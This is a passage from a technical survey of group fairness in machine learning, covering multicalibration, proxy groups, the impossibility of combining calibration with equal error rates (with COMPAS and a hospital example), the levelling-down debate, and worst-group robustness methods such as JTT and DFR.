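- the family is flexible enough to combine any two of its models, using one for members of a group and the other for everyone else.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ordinary training produced a model that was not the best available for some group. Using a better model for that group alone would lower the average loss, and the second condition guarantees that the combined model is still in the family. This contradicts the fact that ordinary training found the lowest average loss in the family. With a suitable loss, such as squared error, the trained model is also calibrated within each group.

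The theorem's guarantee covers only part of a group that is partly recoverable from the inputs. Suppose the inputs identify 70% of a group's members and no outsiders. Ordinary training then does as well on those 70% as the group's own best model would, but there is no guarantee for the other 30%.

Singh and colleagues tested this with five types of model on 36 datasets. They included the group among the inputs, so the first condition held by design. For all five types, statistical tests on held-out data ruled out an average worst-group accuracy more than one percentage point below that of minimax training. Flexibility mattered, though. With decision trees only two levels deep, they could no longer confirm that the two kinds of training were equivalent.

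The theorem concerns loss on the training data, which limits what it can show about large neural networks. A network that fits every training case perfectly has zero loss in every group, so it meets the minimax standard in training but may still do badly on new members of a small group. The first condition also fails for groups defined partly by the outcome, such as those in Waterbirds, because no input reveals the outcome exactly. This is one reason fairness studies and robustness benchmarks can disagree about whether ordinary training is good enough.

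### Multicalibration

So far, calibration within groups has been a by-product of getting close to $p(X)$, which may be too complicated to learn. Multicalibration is a more modest goal. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, start from a collection $C$ of groups, each defined by a rule that a computer can apply to the inputs. A predictor is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on $C$ if, for every group $S$ in $C$ and every predicted value $v$,

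$$\bigl|\,v - \text{average true probability among members of } S \text{ with prediction } v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

with the exception of at most a fraction $\alpha$ of each group.

Fitting one calibration map per group is not enough because the groups may overlap. A 70-year-old woman belongs to both "women" and "over 60", and the two maps might give her different probabilities. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, adds that separate maps also become impractical when there are too many groups to list, such as all the groups a small decision tree could pick out.

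The algorithm makes one correction at a time:

1. Give everyone a prediction of 0.5, or start from an existing model's scores.
2. Divide the predictions into bins of width $\lambda$.
3. Look for a group and a bin in which the average prediction differs from the observed rate of positive outcomes by more than the tolerance. Skip combinations with very few people.
4. Shift the predictions of everyone in that group and bin by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
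5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, re-sorting people into bins as their predictions change, until no such group and bin remain.
6. Give everyone in the same bin the bin's average prediction.

Suppose the hospital lists two groups, "everyone" and the smaller group, which it can identify from its records, and sets the tolerance at 0.05. The first correction moves the smaller group's 0.3 to 0.6. That leaves only larger-group patients at 0.3. When the algorithm checks "everyone" at that score, it finds a rate of 22.5%, so the second correction moves them to 0.225. The third correction moves the smaller group's 0.05 to 0.17. The remaining patients at 0.05 have a rate of 3.9%, which is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops, and the hospital did not need to list the larger group.

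With overlapping groups, a correction for one can partly undo an earlier correction for another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof tracks the total squared distance between the predictions $x_i$ and the true probabilities $p_i^*$. If a correction shifts $m$ people by $\delta$, and $\delta$ is exactly the average of $p_i^* - x_i$ among them, then

$$\sum_i (p_i^* - x_i)^2 - \sum_i (p_i^* - x_i - \delta)^2 = m\delta^2$$

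Every correction therefore brings the predictions as a whole closer to the truth, even if it makes them worse for some group. The distance starts at no more than the size of the population and can't fall below zero. Because the algorithm skips small errors and small sets of people, each correction reduces the distance by at least a minimum amount. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, the number of corrections is at most on the order of $1/(\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$, even when the observed rates are slightly off.

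The same argument explains why multicalibration does little harm to accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting an existing model this way raises its expected squared error by less than $6\alpha$, and that a correction that changes the predictions a lot makes them more accurate.

Before running the algorithm, a developer has to specify the collection of groups, the smallest group size and the tolerance. The developer doesn't need a record of each person's ethnicity or sex, but the rules that define the groups can use only the available inputs. If those inputs are too limited to identify the qualified members of a disadvantaged community, multicalibration won't protect them, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Specifying more groups gives more protection, but the basic algorithm's computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

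### How many examples multicalibration needs

The later bins depend on the earlier corrections, so an algorithm that keeps reusing its calibration set may correct for chance patterns in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limited this with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much any one person's data can affect the result. Their method still needed a great many examples.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples are necessary and sufficient to reach error $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The error is the largest ECE of any group after weighting each group's ECE by its share of the population. The original algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^7$ examples by the same measure. If the list of groups is fixed, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough,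 because one can split the population into every combination of groups and predict the observed rate in each. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, so the constant factor may be large.

The method that reached $1/\varepsilon^3$ chose its predictions partly at random, so two patients with identical records could get different scores. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a predictor that needs about as many examples but always assigns the same score to the same input.

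Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker guarantee that needs fewer samples. It requires the predictor to be calibrated over the whole population and its average error in each group to be close to zero. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, find that random predictions do help for this guarantee. The table compares the guarantees when the number of groups is moderate.

| Guarantee | Examples needed, roughly | Increase when the permitted error halves |
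|---|---|---|
| Calibration for the whole population | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random predictions | $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed predictions | $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 8 times |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | $1/\varepsilon^7$ | 128 times |

The number of groups has little effect on how many examples multicalibration needs. It adds a term of about $\log|C|/\varepsilon^2$, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles that term. Okoroafor considers collections of groups too large to list, which the algorithm searches with an ordinary learning procedure. It then needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the collection is. For some collections, measuring the multicalibration error of a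 given predictor takes more computation than training a multicalibrated one, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to check someone else's model.

These worst-case rates don't translate directly into sample sizes for real datasets. Weighting error by group size also allows large errors in small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows its predictions to be off by 50 percentage points on average. Keeping them within 5 points requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001. The original definition avoids this by measuring error relative to the group's size, but it then needs more examples as the smallest group shrinks.

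### Groups known only through a prediction

If a group can't be computed exactly from the inputs, one can try to predict it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model's developer has inputs and outcomes but no group labels. Someone else has inputs and group labels, and uses them to train a proxy $\hat{g}$ that predicts who belongs to the group $g$. The developer receives the proxy and its error rate, $\text{err}(\hat{g})$, which is the share of all people it misclassifies.

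They prove that the model's error on the true group is bounded by quantities that the developer can compute:

$$\text{ECE}(g) \le \text{ECE}(\hat{g}) + \min\Bigl(\text{err}(\hat{g}),\ \sqrt{\text{MSE} \cdot \text{err}(\hat{g})}\Bigr)$$

MSE is the model's mean squared error, here the Brier score, and the ECE is again weighted by group size. The true and proxy groups differ only in the people the proxy misclassifies, and each of these people can contribute an error of at most 1, which gives the first term in the minimum. The second term is smaller when the model predicts outcomes better than the proxy predicts the group, because the model's predictions then tend to be accurate even for misclassified people.

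The developer can't improve the proxy but can lower the other parts of the bound by multicalibrating the model on the proxy groups. Bharti and colleagues did this on three datasets, two of them from a 2018 census survey of about 200,000 Californians. The last two columns give the highest bound among the groups when the starting model is a decision tree.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Examples of proxy error | Bound before | Bound after |
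|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | race | Black women 2.7%, white women 12.2% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | sex | Black women 0.5%, women 7.9% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from 127,118 chest X-rays | race and sex | women 2.7%, white patients 9.2% | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The proxies predicted the hidden attributes from related information in the other data. In the insurance task, one input recorded whether a person had given birth in the past year, which helped to predict sex. In the third task, the proxies predicted race and sex from the X-ray.

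The large improvements came partly from a poor starting point. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network trained on the images began with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and further adjustment made almost no difference to either.

The bounds are also weaker for small groups than they appear. A group that makes up 3% of the population can't have a weighted ECE above 0.03, however bad its predictions are, so a bound of 0.13 guarantees nothing about it. Low proxy error can mislead for the same reason. A proxy that placed nobody in such a group would be wrong about only 3% of the population, close to the 2.7% error reported for Black women in the income task.

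*Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) studies groups that nobody has defined in advance. It treats the population as a mixture of overlapping clusters, so a person's features give only a probability of belonging to each cluster. Its method calibrates for every plausible clustering at once, instead of finding the clusters first and then calibrating within them. After $T$ predictions, the method's total calibration error is of the order of $T^{1/2}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for finding the clusters first. For a million predictions, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants. The method also works when the clusters are too close together to tell apart. But the paper assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome whichever cluster they come from, which rules out the hardest case.

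### A group that leaves no trace

In the hardest case, the inputs reveal nothing about the group, but the group still affects the outcome. Suppose the hospital's 100 patients with a score of 0.3 have identical records. Twelve of the 20 patients from the smaller group are sick, and so are 18 of the 80 from the larger group.

The true $p(X)$ is 0.3 for all of them, which is 30 percentage points too low for the smaller group. The excess risk in Liu and colleagues' bound is 0.0225, all of it because the group label is missing from the inputs, and the tighter version of the bound limits the smaller group's gap only to 0.34. More data would not change this. Multicalibration doesn't help either. Any group defined by the inputs contains all 100 patients or none of them, and the rate among all 100 is 30%, so the algorithm has nothing to correct, however many groups it checks.

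The best proxy assigns nobody to the smaller group and has an error of 20%, so Bharti and colleagues' bound is 0.2. The bound holds, since the true weighted error is 0.06, but the weighted error of a group this size could not exceed 0.2 anyway.

Worst-group accuracy has the same limit. Sending all 100 patients home is right for 40% of the smaller group and 77.5% of the larger. Calling them all back is right for 60% of the smaller group and 22.5% of the larger. An oracle would call back only the smaller group's patients and be right for 60% and 77.5%, respectively.

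Information that partly identifies the group helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose the records include postcodes, and 16 of the 20 patients in the smaller group live in one postcode area, along with 16 of the 80 others. If disease depends only on the group, the disease rate is 41% inside the area and 25% outside it. A calibrator that uses the postcode raises the smaller group's average prediction from 0.30 to 0.38, when it should be 0.60. Nobody's prediction crosses 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change.

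Without such a trace, the hospital could not discover the problem from its inputs and outcomes. It would see 30 sick patients among 100 identical records, just as it would if both groups had a rate of 30%. A one-off survey of group membership could reveal the gap, but staff would still need to know each new patient's group, or have a new test that reflects it, to tell who should get a predicted risk of 0.6.

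## Theory: the conflict between calibration and equal error rates

Calibrating the hospital's two groups separately left false positive rates of 2.6% in the larger group and 16.7% in the smaller. Three papers from 2016 and 2017, each under different assumptions, prove that gaps like this are usually unavoidable.

All three discuss a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the US from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica correctly reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

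### Why an equally reliable label gives unequal error rates

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers a classifier that flags everyone whose score passes a cut-off. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who turn out positive. Predictive parity, the property Northpointe defended, means the PPV is the same in every group.

Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, the share who are positive. If FNR is the false negative rate, the classifier correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ people. For each of these there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the $(1-p)N$ people who are negative gives the false positive rate:

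$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| Base rate | Positive | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Negative | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 800 | 5% |

If two groups have different base rates and a classifier has the same PPV in both, it can't also have the same FPR and the same FNR in both. For example, its flags can be right 80% of the time in both groups, and it can miss 20% of positives in both, while a negative person in the group with the higher base rate is four times as likely to get a false alarm. The exception is a classifier that never raises a false alarm, since its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 whatever the base rate.

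In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the two groups had equal PPVs and FNRs, this difference in base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also had a lower FNR for Black defendants. The gap in false positive rates was still large at a cut-off of 7, though some critics had said that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low.

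Scores can be calibrated within each group and still violate predictive parity. In the hospital, after each group's scores are calibrated separately, 90% of the larger group's flagged patients are sick, compared with 75% of the smaller group's. Chouldechova's theorem assumes predictive parity, so it doesn't establish what happens when scores are calibrated within groups.

### The theorem for calibrated scores

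Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, deal with the scores themselves, without a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people who are negative have the same average score in each group;
- people who are positive have the same average score in each group.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the inputs allow perfect prediction. Let $x$ be the average score of negative people and $y$ that of positive people, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of positives. Dividing by the size of the group gives

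$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

If $y$ were below 1, then $x/(1-y)$ would have to equal $p/(1-p)$ in both groups, which is impossible when the base rates differ. So $y$ is 1 and $x$ is 0, which is perfect prediction.

In the hospital, 22.8% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group are sick. Separate calibration narrows one gap in average scores and widens the other:

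| Scores | Sick, larger group | Sick, smaller group | Healthy, larger group | Healthy, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Separate maps | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet them, but a more useful score might not. Some researchers calibrate groups to a common base rate, but the resulting scores don't match the real rates where those differ between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even for the three conditions to nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect.

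Having the group labels does not remove the conflict. The theorem covers every rule that turns inputs into scores, even when the inputs reveal the group, and it applies to human judges as well as software. A method that knows the groups can calibrate each one, but it can't also equalise both average scores across groups. More data or better inputs help only by bringing predictions closer to perfect.

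The conflict depends on the definition of fairness. It does not arise under the definition Brahmbhatt and colleagues use, because calibration within groups guarantees fairness in their sense. In their example, 20% of women and 70% of men in the data are doctors (the rest are nurses), and a model that predicts those same shares counts as perfectly fair. A model is unfair under this definition if it exaggerates an existing gap, but not if it merely reproduces it.

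### Equalising one kind of error

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) ask what is still possible if both kinds of error need not be equal across groups. They allow a separate calibrated classifier for each group, so they assume group labels are available throughout. They also count errors by degree. For example, a score of 0.7 contributes 0.3 to the false negative rate if the patient is sick, and 0.7 to the false positive rate if the patient is healthy.

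For a calibrated classifier, these two rates are tied together by the base rate:

$$\text{FNR} = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\text{FPR}$$

Calibration is therefore compatible with equalising either the false positive rate, the false negative rate, or one weighted sum of the two across groups. If the base rates differ, equalising two different weighted sums while staying calibrated requires perfect prediction.

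Adding even one equal-error constraint to calibration can increase errors. Pleiss and colleagues assume that nobody can improve the classifier for the worse-served group, so the only option is to make the other group's classifier worse. Their method replaces the scores of a randomly chosen share of the better-served group with that group's base rate. This preserves calibration, and they prove that no other method that meets both requirements makes fewer errors.

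Suppose the hospital wants sick patients to have the same average score in both groups. Under separate maps, the average is 0.74 in the larger group and 0.63 in the smaller one, so the hospital would have to replace the scores of 21% of the larger group with 0.23. About 39 patients who had scored 0.9 would drop below the threshold, and about 35 of them are sick. Staff would call back 62% of the larger group's sick patients instead of 79%, and the smaller group would not benefit.

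Equalising the average score of healthy patients across the two groups is impossible here. The smaller group's average is 0.25, while a calibrated program can raise the larger group's average to at most 0.23, by giving everyone in that group the base rate.

Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle with COMPAS, where no calibrated solution could equalise the false positive rates. On an income dataset, they could equalise false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. Only the heart disease classifier needed little change, because the weighted combination of error rates they had chosen to equalise was already almost equal for middle-aged and older patients. They conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to try to partly satisfy both.

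### Three aims

Ignoring the random replacement of scores, the hospital has three options:

| Option | Healthy patients called back (larger / smaller) | Sick patients missed (larger / smaller) | Accuracy (larger / smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, threshold 0.5 | 2.6% / 3.3% | 21% / 55% | 93.2% / 76% |
| Original scores, threshold 0.3 | 11.5% / 16.7% | 12% / 25% | 88.3% / 80% |
| Separate maps, threshold 0.5 | 2.6% / 16.7% | 21% / 25% | 93.2% / 80% |

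The original scores are best at equalising false positives, while the separate maps are best at equalising missed disease and are the only option that gives calibration in each group. The lower threshold and the separate maps have the same worst-group accuracy.

**Equal error rates.** The argument for this aim is that people in the same position should run the same risk of a mistake. A defendant who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher score than a similar defendant from another group. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, non-reoffenders' average sentences differ between the groups by that amount times the difference in false positive rates. If the label adds two years and the false positive rates are 20% and 5%, as above, non-reoffenders in the first group serve 3.6 months longer on average.

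The main objection to equal error rates is that they may require treating people with the same risk differently, or making predictions worse for one group. Defenders can reply that the measured risk may be unfair. COMPAS's critics and supporters both relied on records of new arrests, and if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a calibrated score reproduces that disparity. This is a good reason to doubt the data, but it also applies to false positive rates calculated from the same records.

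The argument for **calibration in every group** is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so that whoever uses it has no reason to consider group membership. This matters most when predictions guide who gets help. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) studies tutoring software that estimates how likely a student is to answer correctly. Developers sometimes remove the difference in average predictions between two groups. If the difference is real, the software then overestimates the students who are behind and offers them less help.

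They also calculate the smallest increase in squared error that this removal can cause when the model can't use the group label:

$$\frac{p_0\,p_1\,\Delta^2}{R^2}$$

The groups' shares are $p_0$ and $p_1$, $\Delta$ is the gap that the best model predicts, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. For a given gap, correcting the predictions adds more error when the inputs identify the group poorly. In one neural network that predicted students' answers, the correction raised the Brier score by 0.021 on average.

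A calibrated classifier can still neglect a group. Giving every patient in the smaller group a score of 0.4 would satisfy calibration, but all 40 sick patients would go home. Defenders of calibration can answer that it is a minimum requirement, to use alongside a measure such as the Brier score. Pleiss and colleagues' equation supports this. Among calibrated classifiers for one group, a lower false positive rate always comes with a lower false negative rate, so there is no conflict about which classifier is better for that group.

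**Minimax fairness** means choosing the model whose highest group error is as low as possible (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021, *Minimax Group Fairness*). No group has a higher error under this model than under the best model with equal group errors. The equal-error model is one of the candidates, and all its groups have the same error, so the minimax model's highest group error can't exceed that shared error.

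Their algorithm first weights each group by its size and fits a model to the weighted data. It then raises the weights of the groups with the highest errors, fits another model, and repeats these two steps. The final predictor picks one of these models at random for each case. The algorithm needs group labels only for training.

On COMPAS data, the highest group error with this method was about 0.325. A method that forced equal errors across race and sex gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39, so equalizing errors made even the worst-served group worse off. These errors were measured on the training data. For new cases, the size of the smallest group's sample limits how strong the guarantee can be.

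When only one kind of error counts, a useless program can satisfy minimax fairness. For example, a program that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every group, which is a perfect minimax score. Diana and colleagues therefore limit each group's false positive rate and minimise overall error within that limit. On COMPAS, a limit of 5% gave an overall error of 0.39, compared with 0.44 when they allowed no false positives.

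Minimax fairness can also increase error for the other groups. Diana and colleagues predicted violent crime in US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. As the highest group error fell to just under 0.02, the error for white communities rose from 0.005 to nearly the same level. In the hospital example, lowering the shared threshold to 0.3 prevents four mistakes in the smaller group but causes 44 more in the larger one. The lower threshold is still better under strict minimax fairness, because only the worst-served group's error matters.

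Its supporters answer that developers can accept a slightly higher worst-group error when this greatly reduces the total error, and Diana and colleagues provide an algorithm for doing so. Supporters also argue that the trade-off may come from making groups share a model that is too simple. Singh and colleagues prove that no group has to do worse for another to do better if the inputs identify the groups and the model is flexible enough. With separate maps, the hospital gets the same 80% for the smaller group without making the larger one worse off.

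### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that methods for equalising error rates often harm one group without helping another. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients. Developers first flag more borderline Black patients, until further changes would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, which leads to more missed cancers and helps no Black patient.

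They argue that this happens by default. A rule that two groups must have equal rates doesn't specify what that rate should be, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the rule. Changing predictions for borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, so raising one group's rate a little and lowering the other's sacrifices less accuracy than bringing the worse-served group all the way up.

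In standard examples from two software toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the better-served group lost while the other gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these examples alone don't show whether the loss was avoidable. They add that developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides which group gained and which lost.

Definitions of levelling down also differ on whether the loss must be avoidable. For Hounzinhin and colleagues, a change levels down if it narrows a gap while lowering any group's average outcome. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that are unnecessary for another group's gain. The hospital's lower threshold narrows the accuracy gap but leaves the larger group worse off, so it levels down by the first definition. Whether it does by the second depends on group labels, because the hospital can avoid the loss if it has them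 but may have no better way to help the smaller group if it doesn't.

One reply from defenders of equality measures is that most egalitarian philosophers also value welfare, so they can regard levelling down as better in one respect but worse overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, but answer that a method that measures only the gap between groups cannot count the loss of welfare.

Another reply is that making one group worse off can serve a larger purpose. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts considered same-sex marriage, and supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as a step towards equality. A developer might likewise withhold a model that works well for only one group, to force someone to improve it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think they are rare in machine learning, where the losses are usually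 unintended. They also point out that giving one patient an accurate diagnosis does not deprive another patient of one.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, question whether group measures express an ideal of equality. In their account, one first decides what each individual should receive. Real systems fall short of that ideal, and group measures test whether some groups unfairly bear the shortfalls. The ideal need not be equality. For example, if ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and there are only forty units, equal shares would give each person four units and all ten would die.

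This account requires checking both how close the system comes to the ideal for individuals and how its remaining mistakes are spread across groups. A hospital that closed a gap by missing more cancers would do worse on the first check. The reply justifies measuring gaps, which Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider useful as a warning, but it gives less support to methods that select a model by the size of the gap alone.

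Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, such as detecting at least 75% of disease cases in every group. Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help meet such a minimum. On a census income dataset, they raised the rate of positive decisions for women to the men's rate without changing the men's, but this reduced accuracy more than ordinary equalisation did. Hounzinhin and colleagues similarly found that setting a minimum level of knowledge for each group prevented levelling down in a tutoring simulator.

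The minimum-rate method sets a separate threshold for each group, so it needs group labels at deployment, which the law may restrict. It also tends to increase positive decisions. If the hospital can scan only 200 people, extra callbacks in one group mean fewer in the other, and someone has to decide how to divide them.

### Relative improvement

Worst-group measures treat a given amount of error as equally important in every group, even if one group is much harder to predict. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, instead measure how much of the possible improvement each group receives:

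$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{shared}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{own}}}$$

Each $L$ is an average loss within the group: $L_{\text{baseline}}$ for a simple baseline, such as predicting the same average for everyone, $L_{\text{shared}}$ for the shared model, and $L_{\text{own}}$ for the best model for that group alone. A value of 0 means the shared model does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it does as well as the group's own model. The aim is to maximize the lowest value across groups.

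In the hospital example, the baseline gives everyone a score of 0.245, and each group's best model is its own map from the classifier's score. Measured by Brier score, the original classifier achieves 99% of the possible improvement over the baseline in the larger group and 77% in the smaller. Using a separate map for each group brings both to 100%. The Brier scores would still be 0.060 for the larger group and 0.149 for the smaller, because the classifier's score is less informative for the smaller group.

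The choice of measure can matter a great deal when groups share a simple model. Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. Age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from a group's own best model, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions were worse than the baseline. Maximin relative improvement achieved 57% for both groups.

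Large differences in predictability were common. The two groups' possible improvements were within 25% of each other in only 27% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and input.

Han and colleagues justify the measure by treating the shared model as the result of a bargain. If the groups can't agree, everyone gets the baseline, and each group would ideally have its own model. For two groups, maximin relative improvement is the only solution with these properties:

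- no other model is better for one group without being worse for the other;
- swapping the groups' names changes nothing;
- changing the units or zero point of a group's loss changes nothing;
- a wider choice of models never harms a group if the other group's best attainable result stays the same.

It also guarantees that no group does worse than it would under the baseline, provided that the baseline is one of the available models. Some groups could still do worse when a developer replaces an existing model, because that model may have performed far better for them than the baseline.

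The measure depends on what counts as each group's best model. If developers have collected poor data on a group, its own model will be poor, and the shared model can score 100% while serving that group badly. Estimating the best model also requires group labels and enough cases from each group, and the estimate becomes unreliable when a group's best model barely improves on the baseline. Han and colleagues recommend relative improvement when groups differ substantially in how predictable they are, but don't claim it is always the right aim. They leave open how well it works for very large models that can fit all their training data.

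## Benchmark experiments: raising worst-group accuracy by retraining without group labels

A map that uses only the score can't improve how a classifier ranks the members of a group, so robustness researchers retrain all or part of the model. Their groups usually combine an attribute with the outcome, which rules out an oracle as the baseline, so the natural comparison is with retraining that uses group labels. Most of their experiments measure accuracy, and few measure calibration.

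### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but has nothing to do with why an answer is right. In Waterbirds, the pattern is the background. The 4,795 training images divide as follows:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that used only the background would be right for 95% of these images but wrong for all 56 water birds on land.

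In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) measured how much trained networks rely on the background by cutting water birds out of test photographs taken on water and pasting the same birds onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% when the new background was also water and 40.6% when it was land.

Two other benchmarks appear throughout this literature. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Some comments mention groups such as Muslims or LGBTQ people, and a model can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity.

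### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Group DRO can correct for this only with group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu, Behzad Haghgoo and colleagues published in 2021, guesses the groups from a first model's mistakes:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model, counting each of those examples several times.

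If the first model relies entirely on the background in Waterbirds, it misclassifies the 56 water birds on land and the 184 land birds on water. The table shows the share of water birds on each background after these mistakes get extra weight.

| Weight on each mistake | Water birds on land backgrounds | Water birds on water backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 85% |
| 5 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 24% | 22% |
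| 100 | 62% | 5% |

With a weight of 20, the background reveals almost nothing about the kind of bird, so the second model must rely on the bird itself. With a weight of 5, the background still predicts the kind of bird, and with a weight of 100 it predicts the opposite kind. The length of the first stage matters too, because a network trained for long enough classifies every training image correctly, leaving no misclassified images to upweight. Developers have usually relied on group labels to find good settings.

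*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists the original JTT results as a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. When Yang and colleagues ran JTT themselves, they got only 72.0% and 70.0%, even with group labels. This difference between implementations was larger than many of the differences between methods.

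### Retraining only the last layer

An image classifier turns each photograph into a list of features, and its last layer combines them into a score for each class. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, assumes that ordinary training already produces useful features, such as the shape of a bird's beak, but that the last layer gives the background too much weight. DFR is a post-hoc correction that takes little compute, because it keeps the features and fits only a new last layer to a small dataset with equal numbers of photographs from every group.

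The smallest group limits the size of that dataset. Drawing 56 images from each Waterbirds group gives 224 in total. Ideally, the original model did not train on these images, because a network's features can already fit its training images perfectly.

Later versions need fewer group labels. Classifier retraining balances the classes instead of the groups. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to held-out examples on which the first model has a high loss, and uses group labels only for tuning. Other methods need group labels for a fraction of the data.

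The next table gives worst-group accuracy from Yang and colleagues. The first figure in each pair is the accuracy when group labels are available for both training and choosing settings, and the second is the accuracy with no group labels. Without group labels, methods that need groups treat each class as a group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% / 69.1% | 62.6% / 57.6% | 63.7% / 63.2% |
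| JTT | 72.0% / 71.2% | 70.0% / 48.3% | 64.3% / 51.0% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% / 73.1% | 89.0% / 68.3% | 70.6% / 61.5% |
| DFR | 91.0% / 89.0% | 90.4% / 73.7% | 69.6% / 64.4% |

The figures with group labels are somewhat optimistic because the settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy on the test data. Still, group labels barely improve DFR's results on Waterbirds but improve them a great deal on CelebA. A method tested only on Waterbirds can therefore seem less dependent on group labels than it is.

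### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models. For each method and dataset they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best by a fixed rule, and repeated the training three times. Without group labels, average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for JTT, 64.5% for Group DRO and 66.2% for DFR.

The gains depended on what was wrong with the data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, from balancing the data for only one part of the network.

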